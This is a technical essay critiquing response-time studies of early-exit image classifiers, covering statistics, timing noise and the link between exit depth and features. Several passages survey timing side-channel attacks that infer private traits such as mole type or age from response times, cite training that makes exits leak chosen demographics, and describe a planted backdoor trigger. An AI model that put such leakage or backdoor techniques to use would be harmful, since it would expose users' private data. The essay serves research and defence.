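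The selection of images removes pictures that the whole network fails to recognise, but an image that the last classifier gets right may still stop at an earlier exit with the wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues do not report error rates at the exits where the images would have stopped, so Pachella's warning about comparing reaction times without error rates applies here too.

The extra time may also be spread unevenly across the images. *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, a 2026 paper, examined the internal layers of standard classifiers and found two distinct groups of images. In its deeper ResNets, 39 to 43 per cent of images reached a stable answer in the first third of the network, while 39 to 54 per cent needed more than 70 per cent of the layers. If MSDNet behaves similarly, the extra 12 milliseconds could arise because more ObjectNet images belong to the slow group, rather than because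 each image takes a little longer.

### Scenes with an object out of place

The second experiment had much better controls and used SCEGRAM, a set of photographs made for research on human vision. "Scene grammar" is psychologists' term for people's knowledge of which objects belong in a scene and where. A semantic inconsistency is an object that does not belong, such as a clock in a pile of dishes. A syntactic inconsistency is an object in the wrong position, such as a pot attached to the door of a dishwasher.

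Taylor and colleagues used 62 indoor scenes, each in four versions:

| | Usual position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Object that belongs | pot in a pile of dishes | pot on the dishwasher door |
| Object that does not belong | clock in a pile of dishes | clock on the dishwasher door |

The experiments tested two predictions. The first was that if the later layers of MSDNet combine objects with their surroundings, an object that does not belong should delay a confident answer. The second was that semantic inconsistencies would cause this delay but syntactic ones would not, because the network had learned to recognise objects.

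SCEGRAM pairs its scenes so that each object appears once where it belongs and once where it does not. For example, a cup is consistent in a kitchen and inconsistent in a bathroom, while a roll of toilet paper is the reverse. If cups are easier for the network to classify than toilet paper, the effect of inconsistency is exaggerated in the kitchen and reduced in the bathroom. These two biases roughly cancel over the whole set. The ObjectNet comparison did not control for differences in difficulty between objects in this way.

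The analysis divided the confidence scale into four windows, with boundaries at the average confidence needed to reach the next exit's time. Taylor and colleagues then used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares versions of the same scene. Its F statistic is large when an effect is large compared with how much it varies from scene to scene. They reported these results:

| Effect | Result |
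|---|---|
| Semantic inconsistency | F(1,61) = 4.87, p = .031 |
| Window | F(3,183) = 222.59, p < .001 |
| Syntactic inconsistency and all interactions | not significant |
| Semantic inconsistency, with the object removed | F(1,61) = 0.36, p = .55 |

The very large effect of window follows from the procedure, because each successive window covers higher confidence levels, which take longer to reach. The important result is the semantic effect, in which scenes with an object that did not belong took longer on average, as the experimenters had predicted.

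But the effect is small. An F of 4.87 across 62 scenes implies that the average slowdown was about 0.28 times the standard deviation of the slowdowns across scenes. If the slowdowns follow a normal distribution, the classifier was slower on about 61 per cent of the scenes when they contained the object that did not belong, and faster on the rest. Taylor and colleagues do not give the difference in milliseconds.

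The p-value is .031, so modest changes in the analysis, such as a different choice of windows, could affect whether the result counts as significant. The experimenters justify the windows by comparison with studies of human brain recordings, but do not say whether they chose them before looking at the curves. Repeating the experiment on new scenes with the same windows would show whether the result holds.

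It is also uncertain what the network was recognising. The response times show how soon it became confident about something in the photograph, but MSDNet gives one set of class scores to the whole photograph and has no information about which object the experimenters are interested in. In a cluttered kitchen, it might become confident about the dishwasher rather than the pot. Taylor and Taylor describe the effect as a difference in the features needed to classify the objects correctly, but the 2020 paper gives no accuracy figures for the SCEGRAM photographs.

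### One network and many scenes

Researchers who experiment on people usually treat the participants as the sample, testing perhaps 30 and generalising to others. Taylor and colleagues tested one trained network, and repeating the trials would have revealed little because the network always gives the same answer to the same picture. They therefore treated the 62 scenes as the sample.

Taylor and Taylor treat scenes as the sample because, they point out, people's minds have a common architecture, while networks can differ in any way their designers like. This supports conclusions about how this MSDNet would respond to new scenes of the same kind, but not about other networks, or even about MSDNet trained again from a different starting point.

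The experiment found no syntactic effect, but a stronger violation might have slowed the network. SCEGRAM contains photographs of objects hovering in mid-air, for example, but the four versions in this experiment do not include them. The experimenters also did not test whether the semantic effect was larger than the syntactic one, so the results do not establish that the network responds specifically to semantic inconsistencies.

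### The control conditions

SCEGRAM pairs each photograph with another of the same scene, taken with the critical object physically removed. If accidental differences in lighting or camera position had caused the semantic effect, it should have remained in these pictures. Taylor and colleagues found no significant effect in them (F = 0.36).

They took the significant effect with the object and the non-significant effect without it as evidence that the object made the difference. That requires another test, because a result just below the threshold of significance and one well above it may not differ significantly from each other. With one degree of freedom, the square root of F is the size of the corresponding t, so the two effects are about 2.21 and 0.60 standard errors from zero. If they have the same direction, the same standard error and no correlation, the difference between them is

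(2.21 − 0.60) / √2 = 1.14 standard errors

This gives a p-value of about .26. If the effects went in opposite directions, the figure would be 1.99 and the p-value about .05. The correct p-value also depends on how strongly the two effects correlate across scenes, which can't be determined from the published figures. The experimenters could calculate the p-value from their data by subtracting the effect without the object from the effect with it in each scene, then testing whether the average of the 62 differences is above zero.

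Even a clear difference would show only that the object caused the delay, not that the network had represented a relation between the object and the room. A clock among dishes might cause a delay by dividing the classifier's scores between two plausible labels.

The other control used MSDNet with self-distillation, a training method in which the early classifiers also learn from the last classifier's output. This makes the early classifiers more accurate. Taylor and colleagues expected this network to recognise objects well at an early stage and so to show no effect of scene grammar. They report no effect, but they base this on the shape of the curves and give no test statistic.

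Self-distillation also changes the confidence of the early classifiers, and the averaged response time depends almost entirely on that confidence. The effect may have disappeared because the confidence scores changed, whether or not the features improved in the way the experimenters suggest. If the effect had appeared in this network, it would have been easy to interpret as a successful replication. Without a prediction about how much the effect should shrink, the result gives their explanation little support.

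### Slower does not mean later features

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say when MSDNet processes semantic features, because they found no interaction between the type of scene and the window. An interaction would have shown that the delay was concentrated in one part of the sequence. In human brain recordings, by contrast, the response to semantic violations comes earlier than the response to syntactic ones.

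In their review later that year, Taylor and Taylor were less cautious. They wrote that, on average, the earlier classifiers could not have had access to the features needed to classify objects in the semantically inconsistent scenes. They presented this as an inference about how features relate to depth, but the 2020 results do not support it. An average delay could also occur if early classifiers had the relevant features but were slightly less confident.

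Suppose an out-of-place object lowers the confidence at each of the first four exits by 0.05, and each block takes 4 milliseconds. The formula for the mean response time then gives a delay of 4 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 milliseconds. The delay would be the same if the confidence fell by 0.20 at exit 4 alone and still exceeded the confidence at earlier exits. We therefore cannot use the mean response time to tell the first pattern, which suggests a slight disturbance throughout the network, from the second, which suggests a problem at one depth.

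### The claim about five plateaus

Taylor and Taylor's most ambitious claim is about the network's structure. They report that the response times formed five clear plateaus, which "could only occur" if the model had an early-exit architecture with exactly five intermediate classifiers. If this were right, someone without access to a network's internals could count its exits by measuring response times.

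A network whose response times form five plateaus may have more than five exits. Suppose it has six, and its fourth classifier is never more confident than its third. The third will already have reached any threshold that the fourth could reach, so no image stops at the fourth exit and the response times form only five plateaus. Two exits that are very close together could also produce times too similar for the clock to separate.

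The plateaus also do not require intermediate classifiers. A looped network that makes between one and five passes, with a single classifier at the end, would produce five levels. A service that sends each picture to one of five complete networks of different sizes would too. If the clock is reliable, the plateaus do show that the system uses at least five distinguishable amounts of time.

The experiment also didn't really test whether an outsider could discover the exits. Taylor and Taylor knew how many there were, and their program saved a separate time for each, so data recorded at five points in a network would contain five groups of times. A convincing demonstration would involve giving someone only the total times from several unknown networks and checking how often they identified the structure correctly.

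### More than a stopwatch

Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor (2021) extended the work in *Neural Response Time Analysis*, published in *Applied AI Letters*. They again compared ImageNet with ObjectNet and tested predictions about SCEGRAM. They also applied the method to standard networks that they had converted to dynamic inference after training, and reported that response-time profiles are class-specific.

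Adding exits lets the method be used on more networks, but it requires access to the layers, and someone with that access does not need to measure response times.

Taylor and colleagues interpret the class profiles as evidence about the features that define each class. They may be right, but classes also differ in how easily a network confuses them with others. If a network often confuses two breeds of dog, both could have a characteristically slow profile, even if simple features separate them. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would need classes that are equally easy to confuse but differ in the complexity of their features.

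The 2021 paper also states that researchers can attribute differences in response time to features if they have tightly controlled how the inputs vary. SCEGRAM comes close to meeting this condition, but the comparison between ImageNet and ObjectNet does not.

The 2020 paper describes its measurements as "only the softmax output and system clock", which is more accurate than the later subtitle. Even so, the experimenters had much more information than an ordinary user of a commercial classifier:

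| | In the 2020 experiments | For a typical outside user |
|---|---|---|
| Time | at all five exits | total time for the answer |
| Classes | best five at every exit | final answer, perhaps with alternatives |
| Confidence | at every exit | for the final answer, if the operator provides it |
| Threshold | 100 levels from 0 to 1 | the operator's setting, usually unknown |

The analysis depended on the extra information. The sweep and the windows in the SCEGRAM experiment both used the confidence at every exit. Selecting the ObjectNet images involved using the last classifier's answers, even for images on which the network would have stopped at the first exit. An outside user would never see the last classifier's answers for those images, because the network would not have computed them.

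An outsider might still detect the difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet, since it is large and there are thousands of photographs to test. The SCEGRAM effect would be much harder to find. Taylor and colleagues report that the classifier was visibly faster on consistent scenes at confidence levels of around 0.2 and 0.4. An operator who wanted reliable answers might set the threshold at 0.9, where the curves may hardly differ. The outsider would then have only one total time for each version of the 62 scenes, and could not lower the threshold to the levels where the effect appeared.

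## Recovering processing depth from a clock

An outside user of an early-exit classifier gets one total time for each picture, and the layers account for only part of it. A simple model divides the total into three parts:

T = a + C(k) + e

T is the measured time, and a is the time spent on overhead, such as loading the picture and returning the answer. C(k) is the time the machine takes to compute everything up to exit k, and e is noise, which varies from run to run. Only C(k) depends on processing depth.

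Suppose the overhead is 30 milliseconds, and two images leave the network after 8 and 16 milliseconds of computation. Without noise, the totals are 38 and 46 milliseconds. The second image needed twice as much computation, but its total is only 21 per cent longer. The 8-millisecond difference between the totals is still correct because the overhead cancels out.

Subtracting one response time from another cancels the time spent outside the forward pass only if that time is the same for both images. Larger files take longer to upload and decode, so a set of larger photographs could seem to need more layers. Taylor and colleagues avoided this problem by timing only the forward pass, which an outside user cannot do. Even a correct difference doesn't give the number of layers, since 8 milliseconds could be one slow block or two fast ones. The observer also needs to know how long each exit takes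 on that machine.

### Delays that have nothing to do with depth

The first few runs of a network are usually slow because the program is still loading code and reserving memory, so experimenters discard some warm-up runs. Later runs can also be slow after a pause. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied a unit in recent Intel processors that multiplies matrices and powers down when idle. The unit has five levels of readiness, depending on how recently a program used it, and waking it can take up to 20,000 clock cycles. At 2 gigahertz that is 10 microseconds, which is too short to be mistaken for a block of layers but long enough to hide smaller effects.

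Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). The main processor queues operations for the GPU and carries on without waiting for the results, so a program can stop the clock too early. If queueing the layers takes 2 milliseconds and computing them takes 20, a program that reads the clock right after queueing them will record 2. To get the right figure, the program must synchronise, which means waiting for the GPU to finish, both before starting the clock and before stopping it.

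An early-exit network that really stops early already makes the main processor wait for the GPU to some extent, because the confidence determines whether the next layers run. A program that runs every exit and saves a time at each one might not wait. Taylor and colleagues used the system clock and two GPUs, but they do not say whether they synchronised, warmed up the GPUs or repeated any runs. Without synchronisation, their five times could partly reflect how fast the main processor queued the layers. The times would still rise from exit to exit, and ObjectNet would probably still be slower, since that result depends on the confidences, but the 12-millisecond difference could be wrong.

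Batches can delay images just as they delay the tokens of a looped model. Suppose one image in ten needs the last exit. An image that leaves at the first exit then has a 52 per cent chance of sharing a batch of 8 with at least one image that needs the last exit, and a 96 per cent chance in a batch of 32. If the server returns all the answers in a batch together, almost every image in batches of 32 has the response time of the last exit.

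Processors also lower their clock frequency when they get hot. If the frequency falls by 10 per cent, an 8-millisecond gap between exits becomes 8.9 milliseconds. An experimenter who ran all the ordinary photographs first and all the unusual ones afterwards could find a difference in response times caused entirely by the heat.

Other programs on the same machine can delay a response but cannot speed it up, so most times lie close to the minimum and a few are much longer. The median is less sensitive to long delays than the mean. Discarding all times above a cut-off is riskier, because it removes more genuine responses from the slower set. In a distributed system like that of Peng and colleagues, the answer is not ready until the slowest device finishes, and each device's available resources fluctuate.

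Finally, the measured response time includes the time the request and the answer take to cross the network. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, measured a typical round trip of 1.35 milliseconds on a local network and 13.1 milliseconds between New Jersey and a Google server in South Carolina, the latter with a standard deviation of 1.1 milliseconds. Language models served over the internet add further delays.

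### Seconds, exit numbers and operation counts

Under good conditions, an observer can identify the exit from the response time almost perfectly. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, gave three image classifiers six exits each and timed them on a GPU and in an enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor. The closest pair of neighbouring exits was 0.26 milliseconds apart on the GPU and 1.04 milliseconds apart in the enclave. They identified the correct exit from the time alone for between 99.2 and 99.9 per cent of images. They measured times on the server side, without the delays of a public network.

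The times for one of the classifiers, VGG-16, show why seconds are still a poor unit for depth:

| Exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (ms) | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Enclave (ms) | 2.27 | 4.54 | 6.79 | 9.59 | 16.15 | 18.37 |

On the GPU, all the steps between exits take about the same time. In the enclave, the step from exit 4 to exit 5 takes more than twice as long as any other. This uneven timing can reverse a comparison between two sets of images. Suppose half the images in set X leave at exit 2 and half at exit 5, while all the images in set Y leave at exit 4. On the GPU, X averages 1.21 milliseconds and Y 1.33, so Y seems harder. In the enclave, X averages 10.35 milliseconds and Y 9.59, so X seems harder. The network and the exits are the same in both cases, and the calculation includes no noise.

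To study depth, an experimenter who can run the network should record the exit number. This requires access to the program that runs the network, or an operator who reports the exit with each answer, but nobody has to interpret the weights. If the network always takes the same exit on the same input, one run per input is enough.

Exit numbers give every step equal weight, although some steps contain much more computation than others. In Peng and colleagues' classifier, the layers before the first exit need 0.46 million arithmetic operations, and those between the third and fourth exits need 7.4 million. Operation counts are better for comparing amounts of computation. Anyone who knows the architecture and the exit can calculate them, and unlike seconds, they don't depend on the hardware. Seconds are the right measure when the question is what an outsider could find out, or when an outsider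 can't measure anything else.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose two images leave at exits 8 milliseconds apart, and an observer runs each of them n times. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from run to run, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ × √(2/n)

For a gap of d to be three standard errors wide, the observer needs

n = 18σ² / d²

Before rounding, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise. With noise of 20 milliseconds, the formula gives 18 × 400 / 64 = 112.5, so each image needs 113 runs. With noise of 1 millisecond, it gives 0.28, so one run per image is enough.

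The same formula gives the number of runs needed over a network connection. If the only noise were Akinsanya and Brennan's internet noise of 1.1 milliseconds, a single run would separate exits 8 milliseconds apart. Separating the closest exits in Tian and colleagues' GPU measurements would take 323 runs of each image.

These figures assume that the noise is independent from one run to the next. If a server is busy for ten minutes and the observer makes all 113 runs of one image in that time, every run has the same delay and averaging doesn't remove it.

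Repeating a run gives a more precise time for that image but no information about other images. After 113 runs of each of two photographs, the observer may be confident that the two left the network at different exits, but the sample still contains only two photographs. For a claim about out-of-place objects in general, the sample size is the number of scenes, as it was for Taylor and colleagues, not the number of runs.

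Suppose each scene has a consistent and an inconsistent version, and the true delay between them varies across scenes with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. With m scenes, n runs of each photograph and clock noise of σ, the standard error of the average delay is

√((10² + 2σ²/n) / m)

With 20 milliseconds of clock noise, some possible designs are:

| Scenes | Runs of each photograph | Total runs | Standard error |
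|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 124 | 3.8 ms |
| 62 | 10 | 1,240 | 1.7 ms |
| 62 | 113 | 14,012 | 1.3 ms |
| 248 | 10 | 4,960 | 0.9 ms |

With 62 scenes, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 1.27 milliseconds, because the scenes differ. Running 248 scenes ten times each gives a better estimate than running the original 62 scenes 113 times each, and takes about a third as many runs in total.

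### What security researchers have inferred from time

Computer-security researchers study response times to find out whether someone could learn private facts about a user's input from how long the answer took. Their experiments assume nothing about features, so they provide independent evidence that response time carries information about inputs.

Akinsanya and Brennan tested six types of network that vary their computation, including MSDNet. They sent images to a server on a local network, averaged five response times for each image, and trained a small separate network to guess a property of the image from its time. One task was to tell photographs of benign skin moles from malignant ones, where guessing would be right half the time. Another was to identify which of three age groups a face belonged to. The results for four of the networks were:

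| Network | Computation | Mole type correct (chance 50%) | Age group correct (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | fixed | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-110 | fixed | 46.5% | 34.6% |
| AlexNet with early exits | variable | 70.4% | 45.7% |
| MSDNet | variable | 68.1% | 41.5% |

The fixed networks are the most useful part of the design because they serve as a control. They received the same kinds of image over the same connection, but their response times did not help with guessing. This suggests that the information came from the variable computation and not from, say, file size.

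Response times gave only modest information about the class of most images. For BlockDrop, a network that chooses which blocks to run for each image, guesses from response times about which of ten classes an image belonged to were right 25.9 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. For MSDNet, they were right 13.6 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract reports an improvement over chance of up to 9.89 times, but this applies only to one group of BlockDrop images with similar response times. That group contained 4.8 per cent of the images, and 98.9 per cent of the guesses within it were right.

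Accuracy also depended on the operator's threshold. MSDNet's times gave the correct mole type for 73.4 per cent of photographs with strict thresholds and 64.4 per cent with relaxed ones. Over the internet, with ten runs of each image, the figure was 63.9 per cent. The sample behind all the mole results is smaller than it looks, because the 2,400 test photographs were original or altered versions of only 660.

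Akinsanya and Brennan also sorted the times into clusters, but the number of clusters was a poor guide to the number of routes through a network. BlockDrop had 469 combinations of blocks, but its times formed two clusters. The times of VGG-16 also formed two clusters, although the version they timed was a fixed network with only one route.

Later work has shown that training can create a link between time and a property of the input. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian and colleagues trained classifiers so that images with a chosen property tended to leave at a particular exit. In one test on photographs of faces, about 96 per cent of the images that left at the chosen exit showed white men, and about 79 per cent of the images of white men left there. Accuracy on the classifier's actual task did not suffer. In *FedLeaks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) report that one participant in a shared training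 process can also strengthen such links, and that not all networks with variable computation have them naturally.

Response times can be a misleading way to explain a network, because someone can train it to be slow on particular inputs. Two classifiers could be about equally accurate but slow on different groups of people because one of them was trained that way. The measured difference in depth would be real, but it would not mean that either group was harder to classify.

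### Small differences in networks of fixed depth

Even networks that always run every layer take slightly longer on some inputs, and a precise enough clock can detect the difference. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) timed a fixed image classifier on an Intel processor. They reported that, in a ten-class set of photographs, the median time differed between classes in 43 of the 45 pairs.

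Shukla and colleagues used a lenient criterion. They compared each pair of classes in many separate sessions and counted the pair as different if one class was slower in at least two more than half of the sessions. With 100 sessions the threshold would be 52, and two classes with identical times would pass about 76 per cent of the time. They also trained a small network that identified the class from timing data with 99.35 per cent accuracy, but each guess used the median times of 100 images from one class, with each image timed 500 times. Each guess therefore needed 50,000 runs, which helps explain why Akinsanya and Brennan found nothing in fixed networks with five runs per image.

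Shukla and colleagues found a convincing cause. Many image classifiers contain a step called max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window. The software they tested went through the window and updated a stored maximum whenever it found a larger number. For a window containing the numbers 1 to 9, it would update the maximum nine times if they were in ascending order, but only once if the 9 came first. The result is 9 either way, so the extra time didn't affect the network's decision. Adding two lines of code made the step take the same time for every input, without changing the classifier's accuracy.

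The share of zeros in a network's calculations can also affect its response time. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the share of zeros passed between layers depends on the image. *FeatureBleed* (2026) reports that Intel's matrix unit works faster when more of the numbers are zero. The effect was weaker on an Nvidia A100 GPU. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) used the same Intel unit to infer the share of zeros among some of a network's weights from timing alone. A set of images that produces more zeros could therefore run faster at the same depth.

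How a machine stores numbers can matter too. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) used timing and power measurements to recover both the parameters and the inputs of networks on small processors, whether the networks used floating-point numbers, the simpler fixed-point format or binary values.

In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) removed input-dependent timing variation from a few activation functions, the small functions that networks apply between layers. On their processor, the usual version of the sigmoid, one of these functions, took about 221 clock cycles, with the exact number depending on the input. Their version took 88 cycles for every input they tested, and its output differed from the original's by less than 0.00001. A network could therefore make practically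 the same decisions with or without this timing variation.

Tyvodar and colleagues also tested whether random delays would hide which of three functions was running. The delays made individual times look alike, but after about 2,000 measurements the correct function was clearly identifiable. Random noise increases the number of measurements needed to detect a difference in time, but it doesn't remove the difference. The same is true of differences caused by hardware, so an experimenter who repeats the runs enough times may find a significant effect unrelated to depth.

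### A measurement protocol

The following procedure guards against most of these errors:

1. Fix the stopping rule and the batch size, preferably at one image per batch. Run the network several times before recording anything, and synchronise the GPU before each reading of the clock.
2. Record the exit number alongside the time wherever possible. If only the time is available, measure how long each exit takes on the same machine, using inputs whose exits are known.
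3. Mix the two sets of images and run them in random order. Go through the whole collection once before repeating any image, and use a new order each time, so that heat and busy periods affect both sets equally.
4. Estimate the noise from a short pilot test and use it to choose the number of repeats. Average the repeats for each image, then do the statistics on images or scenes.
5. Run the same images through a control network of fixed depth. The best control is the same network with its thresholds set too high for any early exit, because the weights and the early layers are then identical. Test whether the difference between the sets is larger in the early-exit version than in the control.
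6. Report the processor, the GPU, the software version, the number format, the batch size, any frequency limits and the network connection. State where the clock started and stopped, how many runs there were and how unusually long times were treated.

Subtracting the control's difference in step 5 may remove too much. A hardware effect builds up over the layers, so it may be larger in the control, which runs all of them, than in a network that often stops early. If the experimenter also recorded which exit each image took, comparing the times of images that left at the same exit gives a direct estimate of the hardware effect at that depth.

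## Whether a late answer means that complex features were needed

An experimenter who records exit numbers instead of seconds avoids the errors of the clock, but still knows only how far each image went through the network. Taylor and colleagues draw a further conclusion from this depth. They call response time "a direct correlate of hierarchical processing", because they expect complex features to occur in the deeper layers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

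1. Later layers hold more complex features than earlier ones.
2. The network answers as soon as the features it has computed are sufficient for the decision.
3. A late answer therefore shows that the decision needed complex features.

Some evidence supports the view that a late answer means complex features were needed. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six exit classifiers to each of several standard image classifiers, after about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the network's computation. In a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the cats and dogs that the first exit classified correctly looked typical of their breeds. Those that only later exits classified correctly were less typical, for instance because the animal was partly hidden or small in the frame.

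Kaya and colleagues judged whether late answers needed complex features by looking at sample pictures, and did not measure the complexity of any feature. A half-hidden cat also gives the network less evidence, and in Ratcliff's account of human reaction times, weak evidence alone is enough to make a response slow.

### Simple features can act late

MSDNet, the network that Taylor and colleagues timed, fits the idea of a hierarchy of features only loosely. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) that its coarse features remain available throughout the network, and that dense connections carry the output of earlier layers directly to later ones. If the classifier after layer 38 is the first to reach the threshold, it may have used a complex feature that no earlier exit had, or just a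 better combination of simple ones.

A simple feature can even have its main effect in the late layers. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training, that made it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right-hand corner of the picture. They added exits to the network and found that the fourth still classified 87 per cent of the marked pictures correctly, compared with 76 per cent at the fifth exit, 38 per cent at the sixth and 12 per cent at the end of the network. The white square is a very simple feature, yet it changed most of the answers in the last quarter of the computation. An experimenter who knew only that the network settled on "dog" late might have attributed the answer to a complex, dog-like feature.

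The features in the early layers also depend on how the exits were trained. Scardapane and colleagues distinguish three methods: training the whole network and all its exits together, training one exit at a time along with the layers before it, and freezing a finished network and training only the exit classifiers. With the first two methods, errors at the early exits change the early layers, which then learn features that separate the classes sooner.

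Kaya and colleagues found a large difference between joint training and training with frozen layers. When they limited average computation to a quarter of the full network's, a ResNet correctly classified 57.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) with frozen layers and 76.2 per cent with joint training. In another network, tested on Tiny ImageNet, the exit whose accuracy came closest to 90 per cent of the original network's was the sixth with frozen layers and the fourth with joint training.

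The photographs and the architecture were the same in both cases, so an image that "needs layer 30" in one network may need only layer 20 in another, and neither number is a property of the image. Some designers widen the gap between easy and hard images on purpose. Jazbec and colleagues describe a version of MSDNet whose training gives easy images more weight at the early exits and hard images more weight at the late ones.

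### Confidence is not sufficiency

A network with a confidence threshold answers once its confidence is high enough, which is only an indirect measure of whether its features are sufficient. How good a measure it is depends on the network's calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Suppose the first exit has a confidence of 0.8 on a group of images but gets 95 per cent of them right. With a threshold of 0.9, all of these images continue to later layers, although the first exit's features were nearly always good enough.

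It is possible to change the confidences, and with them the exit depths, without changing any feature. Jazbec and colleagues propose a method that takes about three lines of code and can be applied to a finished network. It replaces the softmax with a product over all the exits so far. At exit m, the probability of class y is proportional to

max(f_1(y), 0)^(1/M) × max(f_2(y), 0)^(2/M) × … × max(f_m(y), 0)^(m/M)

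where f_i(y) is the score of class y at exit i and M is the number of exits. A class with a score of zero or less at any exit drops out for good. Suppose a network with five exits gives the leopard photograph these scores at the first two:

| | Leopard | Jaguar | House cat | Softmax confidence | Product confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Exit 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

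With a threshold of 0.9, the network stops at exit 2 if it uses the softmax and continues if it uses the product. The layers have computed the same features in both cases. Jazbec and colleagues intended the method for networks that may be interrupted at any moment, not for use with a threshold, and they report that it is underconfident at the first exits. The method barely reduced accuracy, and it improved MSDNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

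A difference in calibration between two sets of images would have a similar effect. If MSDNet's early exits are more underconfident on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones, the unusual ones will exit later even when the early exits classify them correctly.

Confidence can also be too high. At the final layer of VGG-16, Kaya and colleagues found an average confidence of 0.93 for correct answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, but 24 per cent of the wrong answers had confidence above the average for correct answers. If an early exit makes errors like these, some images leave early even though the features at that exit were not sufficient to classify them correctly.

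Other stopping rules aren't designed to detect sufficiency. When Bolukbasi and colleagues weigh time saved against accuracy lost, they count a loss only where the exit is wrong and the full network would have been right. If the full network would get an image wrong anyway, stopping early loses no accuracy, so the ideal decision is to take the first exit. The trained rules can only approximate this, because they have no access to the correct answers. Still, a fast answer under such a rule may mean either that the image was easy or that the full network would have got it wrong too.

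### Right early, wrong at the end

Kaya and colleagues use the word "overthinking" for cases where an exit already has the correct answer and the network goes on computing. At best this wastes time. At worst the correct answer turns into a wrong one. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, they worked out where each test image first received a correct answer, and how many of these images the final classifier then got wrong:

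| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Final | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct here | 24% | 15% | 14% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 25% |
| Wrong at the end | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 1% | – | – |

The final classifier was right for 59 per cent of the images, but at least one classifier was right for 75 per cent. The 16 per cent that an earlier classifier got right and the final one got wrong make up about two fifths of the network's errors. For 46 images, only the first classifier was right. One of these shows a banana that the final classifier labelled as ice cream. Maps of the parts of the image that influenced each answer suggest that the first classifier relied on the banana's overall shape, while the final one relied on details around its exposed top.

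When an exit gave a correct answer that the network later got wrong, its confidence was only about 0.3 on average, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. In a network with a confidence threshold, these images would therefore tend to continue past the early exits and leave late. An experimenter who saw the late exit would infer that the images needed complex features, even though the later features made the answer worse.

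But a correct answer with a confidence of 0.3 may be partly luck. If an exit gives three breeds of dog similar confidence and the right one happens to score highest, its features were not really sufficient. The table therefore overstates how often the early features were enough, and it doesn't show by how much.

MSDNet has the same problem. Jazbec and colleagues found that it classified about 30 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one. For about 25 per cent, the probability of the correct class fell by at least 0.5 from one exit to a later one. They plotted ten images chosen at random, and for one of them this probability was about 0.75 at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 0.80 at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last. With a threshold of 0.7, the network would have answered correctly by the second exit. With a threshold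 of 0.78, it would have continued past the second exit and might have stopped at the fourth with a wrong answer or at the fifth with the correct one. The exit for this image depends on the threshold, so it doesn't show which features the image needs.

Averages can hide cases where an early exit classifies an image correctly and the last classifier gets it wrong. MSDNet's accuracy and its average probability for the correct class both rise at every exit. Taylor and colleagues' selection of ObjectNet images doesn't exclude such cases, because the top-five criterion admits an image whose correct label was ranked first by an early exit and fourth by the last classifier.

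Narayan N U, Hanawal and Bhardwaj (2022), in *Unsupervised Early Exit in DNNs with Multiple Exits*, use "strong dominance" for the assumption that whenever one exit is right, all later exits are right too. They report that it nearly holds for a language model with exits that classifies film and business reviews as positive or negative. They also warn that it depends on the inputs as well as the network, and may fail when the inputs change.

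For tasks with two possible answers, strong dominance is easy to test. If it holds, the fall in the error rate between two exits equals the share of inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the error rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent but the exits disagree on 16 per cent of inputs. The later exit must then have corrected a wrong answer on 13 per cent of inputs and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3 per cent, since these add up to 16 and differ by 10.

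### Prediction depth

Someone with access to the layers can find out where a network settled on its answer without relying on confidence. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced a measure called prediction depth for this purpose. The procedure for one image is:

1. Record the activity that the image produces at several points in the network, from the raw input to the final softmax.
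2. At each point, find the 30 training images that produce the most similar activity. The most common class among them counts as the answer at that point.
3. Find the earliest point from which all the answers match the network's final answer.

Suppose a network's answers after six successive blocks are lynx, leopard, jaguar, leopard, leopard and leopard, and its final answer is leopard. The prediction depth is 4, not 2, because the answer changed after block 2. If the network had an exit after each block and its confidence first reached the threshold at exit 6, its processing depth would be 6, even though the last two blocks only raised its confidence in an answer that had settled at block 4.

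If a set of images exits the network late but has a low prediction depth, the late features did not change the answers. If the images exit late and also have a high prediction depth, the answers did change late, but not necessarily because of a complex feature.

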